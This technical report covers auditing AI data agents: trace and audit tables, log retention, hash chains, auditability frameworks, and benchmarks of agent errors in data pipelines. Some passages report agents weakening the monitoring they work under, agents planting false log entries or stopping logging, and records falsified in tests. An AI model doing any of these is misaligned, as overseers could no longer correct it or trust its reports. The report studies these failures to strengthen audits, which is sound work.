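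Databricks' *Monitor all AI activity using the unified trace table* describes how the company uses the standard. Its Unity Gateway, which passes agents' requests to models and tool servers, writes spans to a single table, and applications can send their own spans there too. The documentation is less clear about how to join the two sets. It suggests using the trace identifier to replay every step of a failed run, but also lists shared identifiers across steps as "coming soon". A Beta option, which Databricks must enable for each workspace, lets the gateway use the caller's identifier.

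The standard doesn't cover everything an auditor needs. Databricks' *Unified trace table schema reference* uses Databricks' own field names for policy decisions, so a company that moves to another platform will have to translate them. Default settings can also leave out prompts and responses. Anthropic's software development kit records only metadata, such as the model and token counts, until a developer turns on recording of the content.

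OpenLineage is a similar standard for data. When a job starts, finishes or fails, the software that runs it sends an event naming the job, the run and the tables it read and wrote. Optional attachments, called facets, can add the code version, row counts or the run that started this one. Airflow and dbt have integrations. OpenLineage gives each run an identifier that normally differs from OpenTelemetry's trace identifier, so the retailer should store the two together.

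### The record of one action

Suppose the engineer reviews and merges the agent's fix in the morning, and the agent then reruns the nightly job. The values in the audit record below are invented.

| Field | Entry for the rerun | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | 09:12; trace `4bf92f…`; dbt run 88213 | Host, dbt |
| Requester | On-call engineer, request made at 02:20 | Host |
| Agent and model | Repair agent 1.4, instructions version 12, Claude Opus 5.5 | Host |
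| Identity used | Job runner token to start the job; the job's service identity to write the tables | dbt, warehouse |
| Tool and full arguments | `start_nightly_job`, no arguments from the agent; the tool sent job 4417 with no overrides | Tool server |
| Policy decision | Allowed under "nightly job, no overrides", version 3 | Tool server |
| Approval | Engineer, 09:05, for commit `7c1e9a2`; one use, expires 10:05 | Program that enforces approvals |
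| Code version | `7c1e9a2` on the main branch | dbt |
| Tables read | Raw orders, `orders_clean`, `revenue_daily`, with version numbers | Lineage, warehouse |
| Tables written | `orders_clean`, `revenue_daily`, `finance_report`, with old and new version numbers | Lineage, warehouse |
| Row counts | 48,210 raw orders; 48,210 rows in `orders_clean`; 0 blank totals | Verifier |
| Cost | $1.90 of warehouse compute for the run; $0.42 of model usage for the whole task | Warehouse, model provider |
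| Outcome | Succeeded at 09:31; verifier passed | dbt, verifier |
| Retries | Second run of the job that night; run 88207 failed at 02:00 | dbt |

The identity field needs two entries because the account that started the job had no right to write the tables. The arguments field needs both the arguments the agent sent and any the tool added. If the record contained only "no arguments", an auditor would have to find the tool's source code as it was on that date to learn which job ran.

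Rules and permissions change, so the record should include the version of the policy that applied. The platform's log of permission changes can show what else the agent was allowed to do at the time. For example, Databricks logs each OAuth token it issues to a service principal, with the token's scope and lifetime.

Some values arrive after the record should be closed to changes. Warehouse costs, for example, may take hours to appear. Tallam's solution is to add a second record that refers to the first. Model costs are easy to count twice. If Anthropic's software and its Console both send spans to Databricks' table, each request appears there twice with the same token counts.

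The record should also include refused calls. If the agent first tried to start the job from its own branch and the tool server blocked the call, an auditor learns more about the controls from that attempt than from the successful rerun.

### Recording the steps of an analysis

A complete record of calls can still describe a wrong analysis. For example, the retailer's bad repair, which blanks any total that won't convert, would leave a flawless trace. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such mistakes visible by recording more about each step and checking it before the next one.

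The RADAR system gives the agent eight types of operation. `Scan` loads a table and records its source, columns and row count. `Probe` examines chosen columns and reports their values, ranges and share of blanks. `Query` runs SQL, and the agent must name its input tables and its result. RADAR saves the arguments and what it observed so later steps can refer to them.

Before running a query, RADAR compares it with those observations. If RADAR has seen every distinct value in a column and the only ones are "USA" and "Canada", it rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the actual values. It doesn't do this when it has seen only a preview, because a missing value may still appear further down. Distinguishing full checks from partial ones would also help the retailer. If an agent looks at twenty values of `order_total` and finds no currency sign, it has learned little about the other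 48,190, so a reviewer should be able to see that it checked only twenty.

Yan and colleagues tested RADAR on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and counted silent errors, which are wrong results that look normal and come with no warning. RADAR made 289 silent errors, while DS-STAR, an earlier agent that repeatedly checks its own plan, made 405. RADAR failed to deliver anything on 24 tasks, compared with 84 for DS-STAR.

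The two systems differ in many ways, so the tests that switched off parts of RADAR are better evidence of what caused the improvement. Removing the checks, along with their feedback and repairs, raised silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing the part that finds relevant evidence in the source files and tracks how much of each file it has covered raised them to 409. Finding the right data apparently mattered at least as much as checking the operations.

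Wrong transformations fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, but wrong choices of scope or data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. This difference makes sense, because a program that can detect a missing join condition can't easily detect that the user meant a different year.

Even with the extra recording, RADAR averaged 89 seconds per task on the benchmark KramaBench, while the highest-scoring rival took 636 seconds and cost more than five times as much in model usage.

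Even with RADAR, more than a quarter of the tasks ended in a silent error. The counts come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answering questions about data files, so they may not apply to pipeline repairs. RADAR's checks also wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from blanking totals, since the SQL for that is valid. A `Probe` of the result would at least record the 3,120 blanks.

Typed operations help less when the agent uses RADAR's general `Python` operation, because its choices are harder to see in code. When RADAR automatically repairs failed SQL, it keeps both the query the agent submitted and the one that ran. Any tool server that rewrites queries should do the same.

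### What Databricks records

Databricks has four main records of what agents do through its gateway.

| Record | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Who called which service, and when | Little about what the call contained |
| Usage table | Tool names, token counts, latency | No requests or responses |
| Inference tables | Full model requests and responses | Payloads over 10 MiB, some failed requests |
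| Unified trace table (Beta) | Tool arguments, results, policy decisions | Delivery not guaranteed, some failed requests |

According to Databricks' *Unity Gateway observability*, each request to a tool server is recorded in the audit log as an `mcpCall` event. Two identity fields help to separate people from agents. Databricks' *Audit log system table reference* defines `run_by` as the identity that initiated the event and `run_as` as the identity used for authorisation. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, both fields may contain the engineer's name. In that case, a third field, `acting_resource`, identifies the app that acted for the engineer, but not the model or the session.

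According to Nasi's *Expanding agent governance with Unity Gateway*, Databricks logs the identity, time, connection and HTTP method for each tool request, and whether the agent was acting for a user. These records would show that the retailer's agent contacted dbt's server at 09:12, but not which job it started.

The trace table supplies detail that the audit log lacks. It holds the tool's name, the arguments, the result and each policy's verdict. If an administrator runs a policy in trial mode, the table also records what the policy would have blocked. However, Databricks delivers traces on a best-effort basis, so the retailer's table may be incomplete. Databricks advises customers to keep the audit log as their system of record for compliance.

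Neither the trace table nor the inference tables reliably include requests that end in error 401, 403, 429 or 500, as Databricks' *Log requests and responses to inference tables* also warns. Errors 401 and 403 mean a service rejected the caller's credentials or denied it permission, and 429 means the caller exceeded a rate limit. An auditor checking whether the limits worked would look for these requests, so the retailer's own tool server should log every refusal.

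The Databricks audit log omits certain SQL definitions unless the reader is an account administrator or belongs to a special group, so an auditor without that access may think a field was never filled. When someone deletes a workspace, Databricks removes that workspace's audit events older than 14 days. In early 2025, Databricks truncated request parameters over 100 KB and logged scheduled job launches under the name `System-User`, which doesn't identify who set up the schedule.

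Exporting the log protects against some of this, but an export can be incomplete. On Azure, the standard export leaves out some services and all account-level events, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic log reference*.

The audit log can also show who needs a correction after a wrong figure spreads. If the finance department reads `finance_report` through a Databricks dashboard, the log shows who opened the published dashboard, who downloaded it as a PDF and where it was sent by scheduled email.

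### Delays and retention on Snowflake and BigQuery

Warehouses keep their own histories for limited periods. These are the usual figures for Snowflake and BigQuery, which either vendor can change.

| History | Delay | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, recent queries | Almost none | 7 days |
| Snowflake, account-wide query history | Up to 45 minutes | 1 year |
| Snowflake, access history (tables and columns each query used) | Up to 3 hours | 1 year |
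| BigQuery, job history | Almost none | 180 days |
| BigQuery, data access logs | Almost none | 30 days by default |

A program that builds the audit record just after the rerun may find nothing in Snowflake's account-wide history, so it should check again a few hours later. Eight months after the rerun, an auditor would still find the query on Snowflake, but BigQuery would have dropped the job from its history about two months earlier. An annual audit can reach back more than a year, so the retailer should copy the relevant rows to its own storage every day.

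### Making changes to the record detectable

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows new entries but blocks edits and deletions until a set date. The storage should belong to a separate account, because an administrator who can shorten the retention period or delete the whole account can bypass this protection.

A hash chain makes changes detectable even where the storage permits them. A hash is a short value computed from a text, and changing a single character of the text changes the hash. The logging program works as follows:

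1. It computes a hash of the first record.
2. It joins that hash to the second record and hashes the two together. It continues in this way, so that hash *n* = H(record *n* + hash *n* − 1), where H is the hash function.
3. It signs each record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.
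4. At regular intervals, it sends the newest hash, called the head of the chain, to a separate system.

If somebody edits the record of a bad repair to change the number of blank totals from 3,120 to 0, the record's hash changes and no longer matches the one used in the next record. The editor could recompute every later hash, but couldn't forge the signatures without the key, and the chain's latest hash would differ from the copy held elsewhere.

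Removing the newest record is easier to hide, because no later record depends on it. Tallam simulated 2,000 deletions of one record at a random position. A bare chain revealed 88.2% of them, and adding copies of the head raised this to 100%. The 88.2% figure is a poor guide to real attacks, because someone hiding last night's rerun would delete the newest records, which a bare chain would never reveal. The copies also have to be frequent, since if the program sends one every hour, up to an hour of records could be deleted without a mismatch.

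None of these methods proves that the program recorded every event. If the agent takes 100 actions and the program logs 99, the chain of 99 records is still valid. A signature shows which key signed a record, but the record may still be false. The only way to find missing or false records is to compare the log with one made independently, such as the warehouse's list of queries.

### Keeping the agent away from its own records

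The agent's account should not be able to change, delete or redirect its logs, or alter the settings that control them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases where its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they worked under.

An agent that can't delete its logs may still have other permissions that let it stop the recording. On Databricks, renaming the trace table or changing its columns may stop new entries from arriving. An agent asked to tidy up a schema could do this without meaning to hide anything. The logs should therefore be in a catalog that the agent can't access. If a tool server keeps its log in local files, as Boomi's gateway does, the agent shouldn't have command-line access to that machine.

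An agent that sends its own trace spans can add false entries to the audit record, even if it can't delete true ones. The record should therefore keep the agent's entries separate from those written by the tool server and the warehouse.

### Privacy and full records

A fuller record copies more private data. If the agent reads a hundred delivery notes to find out why a step failed, the trace may contain all hundred. The warehouse may mask customer addresses for most employees, but that masking doesn't automatically apply to text copied into a log. Prompts can also contain remarks that the engineer never meant an auditor to read.

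For most calls, the retailer can record the SQL, the table versions and the row counts instead of the results. An auditor who needs the data can rerun the query on the same versions, as long as the warehouse still has them. That record isn't enough for the text the model read just before a harmful action, because an instruction hidden in a delivery note may be the only explanation of what the agent did. The retailer could keep full content for a short time and extend the period for any task under investigation.

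Access to traces also needs care. By default, only the owner of Databricks' trace table can query it. Anyone the owner grants access to can see the traces of every service in the workspace unless a row filter limits them. Databricks recommends setting up the filter before granting access. Alternatively, the owner can tightly restrict the original table and share a redacted copy more widely. Someone has to maintain the redaction, and it will occasionally miss a name in free text.

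Redaction should leave a visible mark such as "address removed". If the field is left empty, an auditor can't tell whether somebody removed the content, the tool returned nothing or the logging failed.

Databricks keeps traces indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention policy to delete them automatically after a chosen period. A customer who deletes rows by hand must then run `VACUUM` to remove the underlying files. A reasonable start for the retailer would be to keep full prompts and results for 30 days and audit records for two years, subject to any legal duty to keep logs.

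Deleting an old record from a hash chain breaks the links. One solution is to keep personal content outside the chain and put only its hash in the record, so the retailer can delete the content and leave the chain intact. A plain hash doesn't protect a phone number, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The program should hash each item together with its own random secret, and delete the secret along with the content. It should also log the deletion, or an auditor won't be able to tell expired content from content that somebody removed to hide a mistake.

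## Checking whether the records can support an audit

Suppose an auditor asks the retailer in July whether a person approved every run of the nightly job that the agent started in November. The retailer may have a signed log, a trace table and a year of query history and still be unable to answer, so the auditor has to compare the contents of the records with the question. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how misleading the existence of records can be, using 64 synthetic cases with evidence about an agent's decision. A rule that accepted the evidence whenever a trace existed was wrong in 48 cases, and a rule that looked for a ledger entry was wrong in 32. These figures don't show how often real records fall short, because Solozobov deliberately made the evidence insufficient in 56 of the cases.

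### Five dimensions of auditability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the verdict an auditor has to give, which covers the action, its circumstances, whether it complied with a policy, who was responsible, and how well protected the evidence is. Each part needs its own kind of evidence, so the paper uses five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the auditor has to establish | Main measures |
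|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did | Action coverage: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary fields recorded for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | The circumstances, such as retries and approvals | Phase coverage: share of the task's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: number of steps, or amount of time, in the missing phases |
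| Policy checkability | Whether the agent complied | Decidability rate: share of rules that the record can settle. Detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Attribution completeness: share of relevant actions with a full chain back to the person who asked |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone could have changed the record unnoticed | Integrity level: 0 for none, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed |

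Several of these measures are paired because a poor log can score well on one measure in a pair. A log that records every tool call but omits the arguments has perfect action coverage and very low fidelity. A log with 90% phase coverage may be missing one step or a thousand.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in phase coverage. If the record shows no retry, an auditor can't tell whether the agent made no retries or the program didn't log them. The retailer can avoid this by recording the start and end of each phase, and by writing "0 retries" instead of leaving the field out.

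Nian and colleagues define an agent's run as auditable if seven measures reach thresholds that the organisation chooses, but they give no guidance on choosing those thresholds.

### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

The framework covers rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". Checking a record against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the record doesn't show which.

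A rule is decidable only if every field needed to check it is recorded for at least one relevant step. If a necessary field is missing from all of those steps, the rule is undecidable, and recording more events in the same format won't help because they will lack the same field.

Nian and colleagues concede that this result isn't deep, but it is useful because the retailer can apply it before the agent has done anything. Someone lists the fields each rule needs and compares them with the log's format.

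The definition is a little too strict, though. Suppose a rule requires approval of a job's exact arguments, but the approval records don't include arguments. A run with no approval at all would count as undecidable, even though a complete approval log with no entry for that run would show that the agent broke the rule.

### What the experiments measured

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with results from three tools that its own authors developed. One tool scanned the source code of six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it. The paper argues that projects with such basic faults are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the scan measured security, not auditability, and a project could fix every reported fault and still log nothing. The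 count may also include many false alarms. When the group scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its plugins by design.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of each decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible when a model takes seconds to reply. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Blocking those 48 is weak evidence that it would block attacks nobody thought to include. The false alarms may matter more to the retailer. If the same rate applied to its agent, a repair with 100 harmless calls would have about a 70% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once, possibly at 02:00 with nobody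 there to release it.

The remaining experiment, in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), concerns missing logs. Each agent's choice of words is slightly altered using a secret key, so an auditor who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a shared text. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a harder test on transcripts of failed tasks, with all agent names removed, it identified the responsible agent in only 21.5–24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods.

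This recovery works only if someone set up the keys before the agents ran. It identifies only who wrote the text, so the retailer can't use it to find out which queries ran or whether anyone approved them.

The three experiments test separate parts of the framework on different systems. *Auditable Agents* doesn't report a complete audit of any deployed agent.

### Judging a claim about many actions

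The auditor's question in July concerns every agent-started run in a month, which is harder to settle than a question about one run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) extends the framework to claims about many runs. A claim is auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. "Our agent is safe" is not an auditable claim because it specifies none of the four.

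Zhao and colleagues add three conditions for calling a claim supported.

The first is coverage, which requires evidence that no relevant action is missing from the records. Suppose the agent's log for November shows 11 starts of the nightly job, all approved. If the agent also started the job a twelfth time without approval and didn't log it, the log would look the same, so an auditor who reads only that log can't safely call the claim supported. The auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write and that no relevant action can bypass.

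The second condition is authorization tied to arguments, which means an independent system has to record that a person approved the values that determine the action's effect. In the paper's example, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The mail gateway records the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of approval for that recipient and file. The click shows only that the agent's interface registered a confirmation.

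The last condition is completeness beyond integrity, since a signed hash chain stays valid even if the agent never logged an action.

Supporting the claim about November requires evidence about every run, but one confirmed run without approval is enough to contradict it, provided the approval log is complete for the relevant time.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the records can't support an audit unless these conditions are met. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the independent records are accurate and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the method, and their worked example uses made-up records.

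### Evidence for comparing two records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the conditions on coverage and completeness. The researchers made the host of a coding agent falsify its own record in 28 runs, by omitting a model reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The host's hash chain still passed verification every time. The researchers also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between host and model, and comparing it with the host's record exposed all 28 falsifications.

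A harder test used 84 new runs from a different model, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered ones. People without the ledger did much worse on a comparable set of records. A majority vote of three readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some replies, such as those that contain several tool calls at once, and saves neither the replies nor the rejections. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs, its record lacked calls that the model had made.

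These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and a data platform would need its own comparison rules. The retailer already has much of the second record, because its warehouse and dbt keep their own histories. Those histories don't cover an email sent by another route or a file read on the agent's machine.

### An audit in four steps

The retailer's auditor can combine these ideas in a short procedure:

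1. Before reading any records, write down each rule and its version, the period, the actions it covers, the records needed and what would count as met or broken.
2. Take the full list of relevant actions from the platform history.
3. Compare that list with the agent's records in both directions.
4. Decide each rule as met, broken or undecidable, and name the missing record wherever a rule is undecidable.

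The order of the first two steps matters because someone who has seen the records may narrow the rule to fit them. Narrowing is sometimes reasonable, but the report should state the narrower rule. In Zhao and colleagues' example, "a person approves every external email" is narrowed to a claim about emails with attachments in one month, under version 3 of one policy.

For the second step, the auditor should search under every account the agent could have used, including the nightly job's service identity. Searching only for the agent's trace identifiers would miss actions that bypassed the host.

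The auditor also has to check that the export is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, recommend stating for each important record whether the collection finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. They cite a verification provider that hashed the responses from thousands of public web addresses. Seventy-four responses were exactly as long as the program's reading limit, so their hashes were valid but may have covered only part of the content. Similarly, a query history export that stops at a row limit may be missing records even if its hash is valid.

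In the third step, an action that appears only in the platform history may mean that the agent's logging failed, that the agent bypassed its tool server, or that someone else used its account. An entry that appears only in the agent's records may be a call that the tool server refused, one that never arrived, or one that the agent made up. The tool server's log of refusals can often show which of these happened. For actions that appear in both, the auditor should still compare the arguments and outcomes.

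The fourth step goes fastest if the auditor looks for a clear violation first. If there isn't one, the rule counts as met only if the list of actions is complete and every action on it complied. A lost approval log doesn't prove that approvals were missing, so the auditor should report the loss as a separate fault.

*Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) gives a test for such verdicts. Removing some records and leaving the rest unchanged may make a firm verdict undecidable but must never reverse it. A language model with a generic prompt broke this rule in 138 of 1,152 comparisons. It also gave firm verdicts on 576 of 768 sets of records that supported none. With a prompt that explained what evidence each verdict needs, it gave such unsupported verdicts in 53 of 533 usable answers. A model can help find records, but a fixed program or a person should make the final decision.

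### The retailer's November

The figures in this example are invented. The relevant actions are those that start a job or build a table. The platform history for November contains 50 of them: 12 starts of the nightly job and 38 trial builds in the scratch schema.

The agent's records contain 47 of the 50 actions. The other three are trial builds from a night when the host crashed before sending the records of its last steps. The records for seven other trial builds include the agent's service identity but not the engineer who made the request, which leaves 40 actions with a full chain of responsibility.

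The retailer requires ten fields for each action. The records of the 12 job starts lack the approved arguments, and those of the seven builds lack the requester. The other 28 recorded actions have all ten fields.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 47 / 50 | 94% |
| Record fidelity | (28 + 19 × 0.9) / 47 | 96% |
| Attribution completeness | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Decidability rate | 8 / 10 rules | 80% |

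Attribution completeness is a share of all 50 actions. Dividing by the 47 recorded ones would give 85%, so the retailer would score higher because it had lost records. The 94% counts a trial build and a rewrite of `finance_report` equally. An agent could omit its three most harmful actions and still score 94%, so the auditor should list the missing actions alongside the percentage. An action that the platform also failed to record wouldn't affect the score.

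The retailer met seven of the eight decidable rules. It broke the rule that the agent's access to order data must end when the repair ends. The permission log shows that the agent's account once kept this access for nine days after a repair.

One of the two undecidable rules requires the agent to tell the engineer about every failed check. Only the host records those messages, and its records for the night of the crash are incomplete.

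The other undecidable rule requires a person to approve every start of the nightly job, including the exact arguments and code version it uses. The auditor begins with run 88391. dbt's history shows that job 4417 started at 09:31 on 12 November, using commit `b52d07c` on the main branch. The approval record gives the engineer's name, the time 09:05 and the words "retry job 4417", but not the job's arguments or a commit.

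The code host shows that `b52d07c` reached the main branch at 09:20, 15 minutes after the approval. The engineer may have reviewed that commit beforehand and approved the run expecting it to be merged, or may have seen only the older code. The approval record would look the same either way, so the auditor can't tell which happened. The other 11 approval records have the same gap.

Recording the arguments and the commit with each approval would let auditors determine in future whether the rule was followed, but it can't repair the records for November. The engineer's memory in July would be weak evidence about one morning eight months earlier. The problem wasn't visible in the 96% score for record fidelity, because a single missing field hardly affects an average.

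### A drill with planted faults

The retailer can test its auditor and its records together by planting known faults. Zhao and colleagues outline a test in which someone seeds violations in a complete set of records and then damages copies of it. The retailer should do this in a test environment with a separate audit store, so that no false entries reach the real one. The person who plants the faults shouldn't be the one who looks for them.

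| Planted fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| None | All verdicts match the answer key, with no discrepancies |
| The job runs a different commit from the approved one | Broken |
| Approval records lose the job's arguments | Undecidable |
| A day of the approval log disappears | Undecidable for that day's runs, with the loss reported separately |
| The agent's log loses one job start, and the planner signs the shortened log again | Action missing from the agent's log, although the signatures verify |
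| The agent's log gains a job start that never happened | Entry with no match in the platform history |
| Platform history for one night disappears | No rule that depends on a full list of that night's actions counts as met |
| A record that no rule needs disappears | No verdict changes |

Solozobov's list of ways to damage evidence suggests further cases, such as two records that name different people for the same action. Each case should start from an otherwise complete set of records, or it will be unclear which fault the auditor found.

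The most important measure is how often the auditor gives a firm verdict that the records can't support. An auditor who always answers "undecidable" would score perfectly on that measure, so the retailer also has to count how often the auditor answers "undecidable" when the records do support a verdict. The retailer should count missed violations and false alarms separately, and record how long each rule takes to check and whether the auditor named the right missing record.

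A small drill can reveal a serious weakness but can't prove that the procedure is reliable. If the auditor gets all 20 cases right, the true error rate on similar cases could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

The retailer should run the drill on its own records, because good results elsewhere may not carry over. In Han's study, a model with a carefully written prompt kept its verdict in all 287 usable benchmark comparisons where only irrelevant records were removed, but in only 13 of 28 comparisons on records from an independently developed system. Dai and colleagues needed a separate rule to read each of their five log formats, so the retailer should repeat the drill whenever an update changes the format of its logs.

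## Failures that remain when agents act through tools

An agent can stay within its permissions and budget, leave a complete audit record, and still write a wrong figure to `revenue_daily`. Other failures break a rule in ways the controls don't cover.

### A wrong figure that passes every test

Suppose the finance department wants `revenue_daily` to show refunds as well as sales, and the engineer asks the agent to add them. The new version needs gross revenue, refunds and net revenue for each day. Payments and refunds are in separate tables, so the agent joins both to the orders, which means matching up the rows that share an order number. These are one day's orders, with invented figures:

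| Order | Payments | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| A | £100 by card | None |
| B | £60 by card, £20 by gift card | £30 |
| C | £50 by card | £10 |

Customers paid £230 and got £40 back, so net revenue is £190. But order B has two payments, so the join produces two rows for it, and each row contains the £30 refund. When the agent's code adds up the rows, payments still come to £230, but refunds come to £70 and net revenue to £160.

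The SQL is valid and the job succeeds. The verifier finds one row per day and no blanks. It also finds that the gross figure matches the orders, because the join duplicated only the refunds. The platform history shows the query and a successful run. The only sign of the error is that three orders went into the join and four rows came out. Snowflake and BigQuery keep row counts for the steps inside a query, but an engineer has little reason to check them when the job has succeeded and the tests have passed.

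The correct code adds up the payments and refunds for each order before joining them. A test can catch the mistake by summing the refunds table directly and comparing the total, £40, with the £70 in `revenue_daily`. Somebody other than the agent should write this test, because an agent that has misunderstood the join may well repeat the mistake in the test.

Some mistakes remain because nobody thought to test for them, and some questions have no correct answer until a person picks one. For example, if a customer buys a coat on Monday and returns it on Thursday, the refund could be subtracted from either day's revenue. The agent will choose a day, and the table will look fine whichever it chooses.

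### How often agents get data work right

Data-eng-bench, which Snowflake released with Bespoke Labs in August 2026, is the benchmark closest to the retailer's situation. It gives an agent a dbt project and a simulated retail warehouse with 579 source tables. In 84 tasks the agent builds new transformations, and in 19 it repairs one that is subtly broken. The resulting tables must pass every one of the task's 10 to 50 hidden tests.

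The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Snowflake's agent CoCo, solved 73.8% of tasks on an average attempt and 64.1% on all three attempts. With Claude Code, the same model scored 69.6% and 60.2%. Snowflake sells CoCo, so CoCo's small lead over Claude Code deserves some suspicion, but the company has no obvious reason to overstate how often its product fails.

If every attempt at every task had the same 73.8% chance of success, only about 40% of tasks would pass three times in a row, rather than the observed 64.1%. The failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which the agent tends to get wrong each time. Running the agent twice and comparing the answers would miss many of these errors.

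Other recent tests give similar figures. *DataClawEval* (2026) ran 16 agents on 100 tasks from industrial data work, including scheduled batches and continuous streams. The best overall score was 74.9, and no agent led on every query engine. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) covers tasks where the agent answers questions about data without changing anything. It reports a top score of 76.6% on 201 questions about the warehouse of the database company ClickHouse.

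The software around the model can greatly affect how well an agent performs. *Introducing ADE-bench* (Chubb, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests agents on real dbt projects. In April 2026 Paradime, a company that sells a data agent, published scores on 43 of the benchmark's tasks, ranging from 39.5% for Claude Code to 88.4% for Paradime's own product. Paradime may have tuned its product to these public tasks, so 88.4% is probably optimistic for anyone else's pipeline.

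Low scores can also mislead. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tasks that each required a whole pipeline. The model loaded the data correctly in 96% of them, but only 22.66% of the final tables were right. The paper then examined 81 failed tasks and found at least one fault in the benchmark itself in 67 of them. Correcting these faults raised the score to 32.51%. The model is now old, but its mistakes are still instructive. Of 660 wrong columns, 221 came from faulty SQL logic and 157 from the wrong type of join. In the retailer's example, the wrong join could have dropped order A because it has no refund.

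Zanoli and colleagues had three engineers independently write the query for 30 columns whose official answer looked wrong. On average, two engineers agreed only 57.8% of the time, so even people don't have a single right answer for some of this work.

A shared definition helps where one exists. Ganz and Perigaud (2026) of dbt Labs found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 90% of questions correctly when it wrote its own SQL, and about 98% when it used metrics already defined in dbt's Semantic Layer. dbt Labs sells that layer, but the result is plausible because the model no longer has to infer what "revenue" means. Poppy (2026), also of dbt Labs, still wants a person to check complex queries with several joins in *5 dbt MCP server patterns that work in production*.

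These scores suggest that a successful run is weak evidence of a correct table. They don't mean that a quarter of the retailer's repairs will go wrong, because the benchmarks favour hard tasks and newer models have come out since.

### A retry that loads the data twice

The retailer's tool server might time out after 60 seconds and return an error while the warehouse finishes the write. The agent can't tell this apart from a query that failed. If the query adds last night's 48,210 orders to `orders_clean` and the agent sends it again, the table ends up with 96,420.

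An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees isn't. Similarly, "replace all orders for 12 November with these" is idempotent, but "add these orders to the table" isn't.

In *ArrivalBench*, Kothari (2026) tested whether agents write pipelines that still work when data doesn't arrive as expected. Eleven models wrote pipelines for 40 tasks, with up to three turns to pass an ordinary test run. Kothari then reran the finished pipelines with the same data arriving late, twice, out of order or after a crash. Every run should have produced the same final table, because the full set of data was the same.

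Ten of the eleven models passed the ordinary run at least 97.9% of the time. Among the pipelines that passed, the share that later produced a wrong table without raising an error was 7.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79.2% for Mistral's Codestral.

Kothari chose deliveries that would cause trouble, wrote all the tasks alone and used one database engine, DuckDB, so these results aren't forecasts for production. Four human data engineers who tried five of the tasks had a silent failure rate of 57.1%, within the models' range. They were unpaid and got no second turn, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people also forget about duplicates when nobody mentions them.

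Adding a one-paragraph warning to the prompt eliminated observed silent failures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although the true rate could still be as high as 7.5%. For Sonnet 5, the warning cut silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5% but raised crashes from 9% to 37%, so the share of pipelines that failed in some way fell only from 51% to 44%. This is still an improvement for the retailer, because someone will notice a crash.

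The crashes came mostly from primary keys, which declare that no two rows may share an identifier. DuckDB enforces primary keys, but standard tables in Snowflake and BigQuery only allow them to be declared, so the same code might load duplicates there without an error.

An incomplete instruction can cause errors even when an agent follows it exactly. Kothari also prompted agents to insert an event only if it wasn't already in the table. Sonnet 5's pipelines often did only that, so when one delivery contained the same event twice, they inserted both copies because neither was in the table yet. In one example, this overstated revenue by 59%.

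In the agent's trace, a duplicate load looks like an error followed by a successful retry. The platform history shows two successful writes, so comparing the two records reveals the duplicate. Preventing duplicates is better, which requires making every write idempotent and having the tool server check what happened to the first query before it sends another. A simple test is for the retailer to run each new transformation twice on the same data branch and check that the second run changes nothing.

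Some duplicates will get past all of this. If the checkout system sends the same orders twice under new order numbers, no rule based on order numbers will find the duplicates. The verifier's comparison between raw orders and `orders_clean` won't either, because both tables contain the extra rows.

### Mistaking production for a test database

A test database is usually built to resemble production, so the two may differ only in address and password. An agent with access to both can easily use the wrong one.

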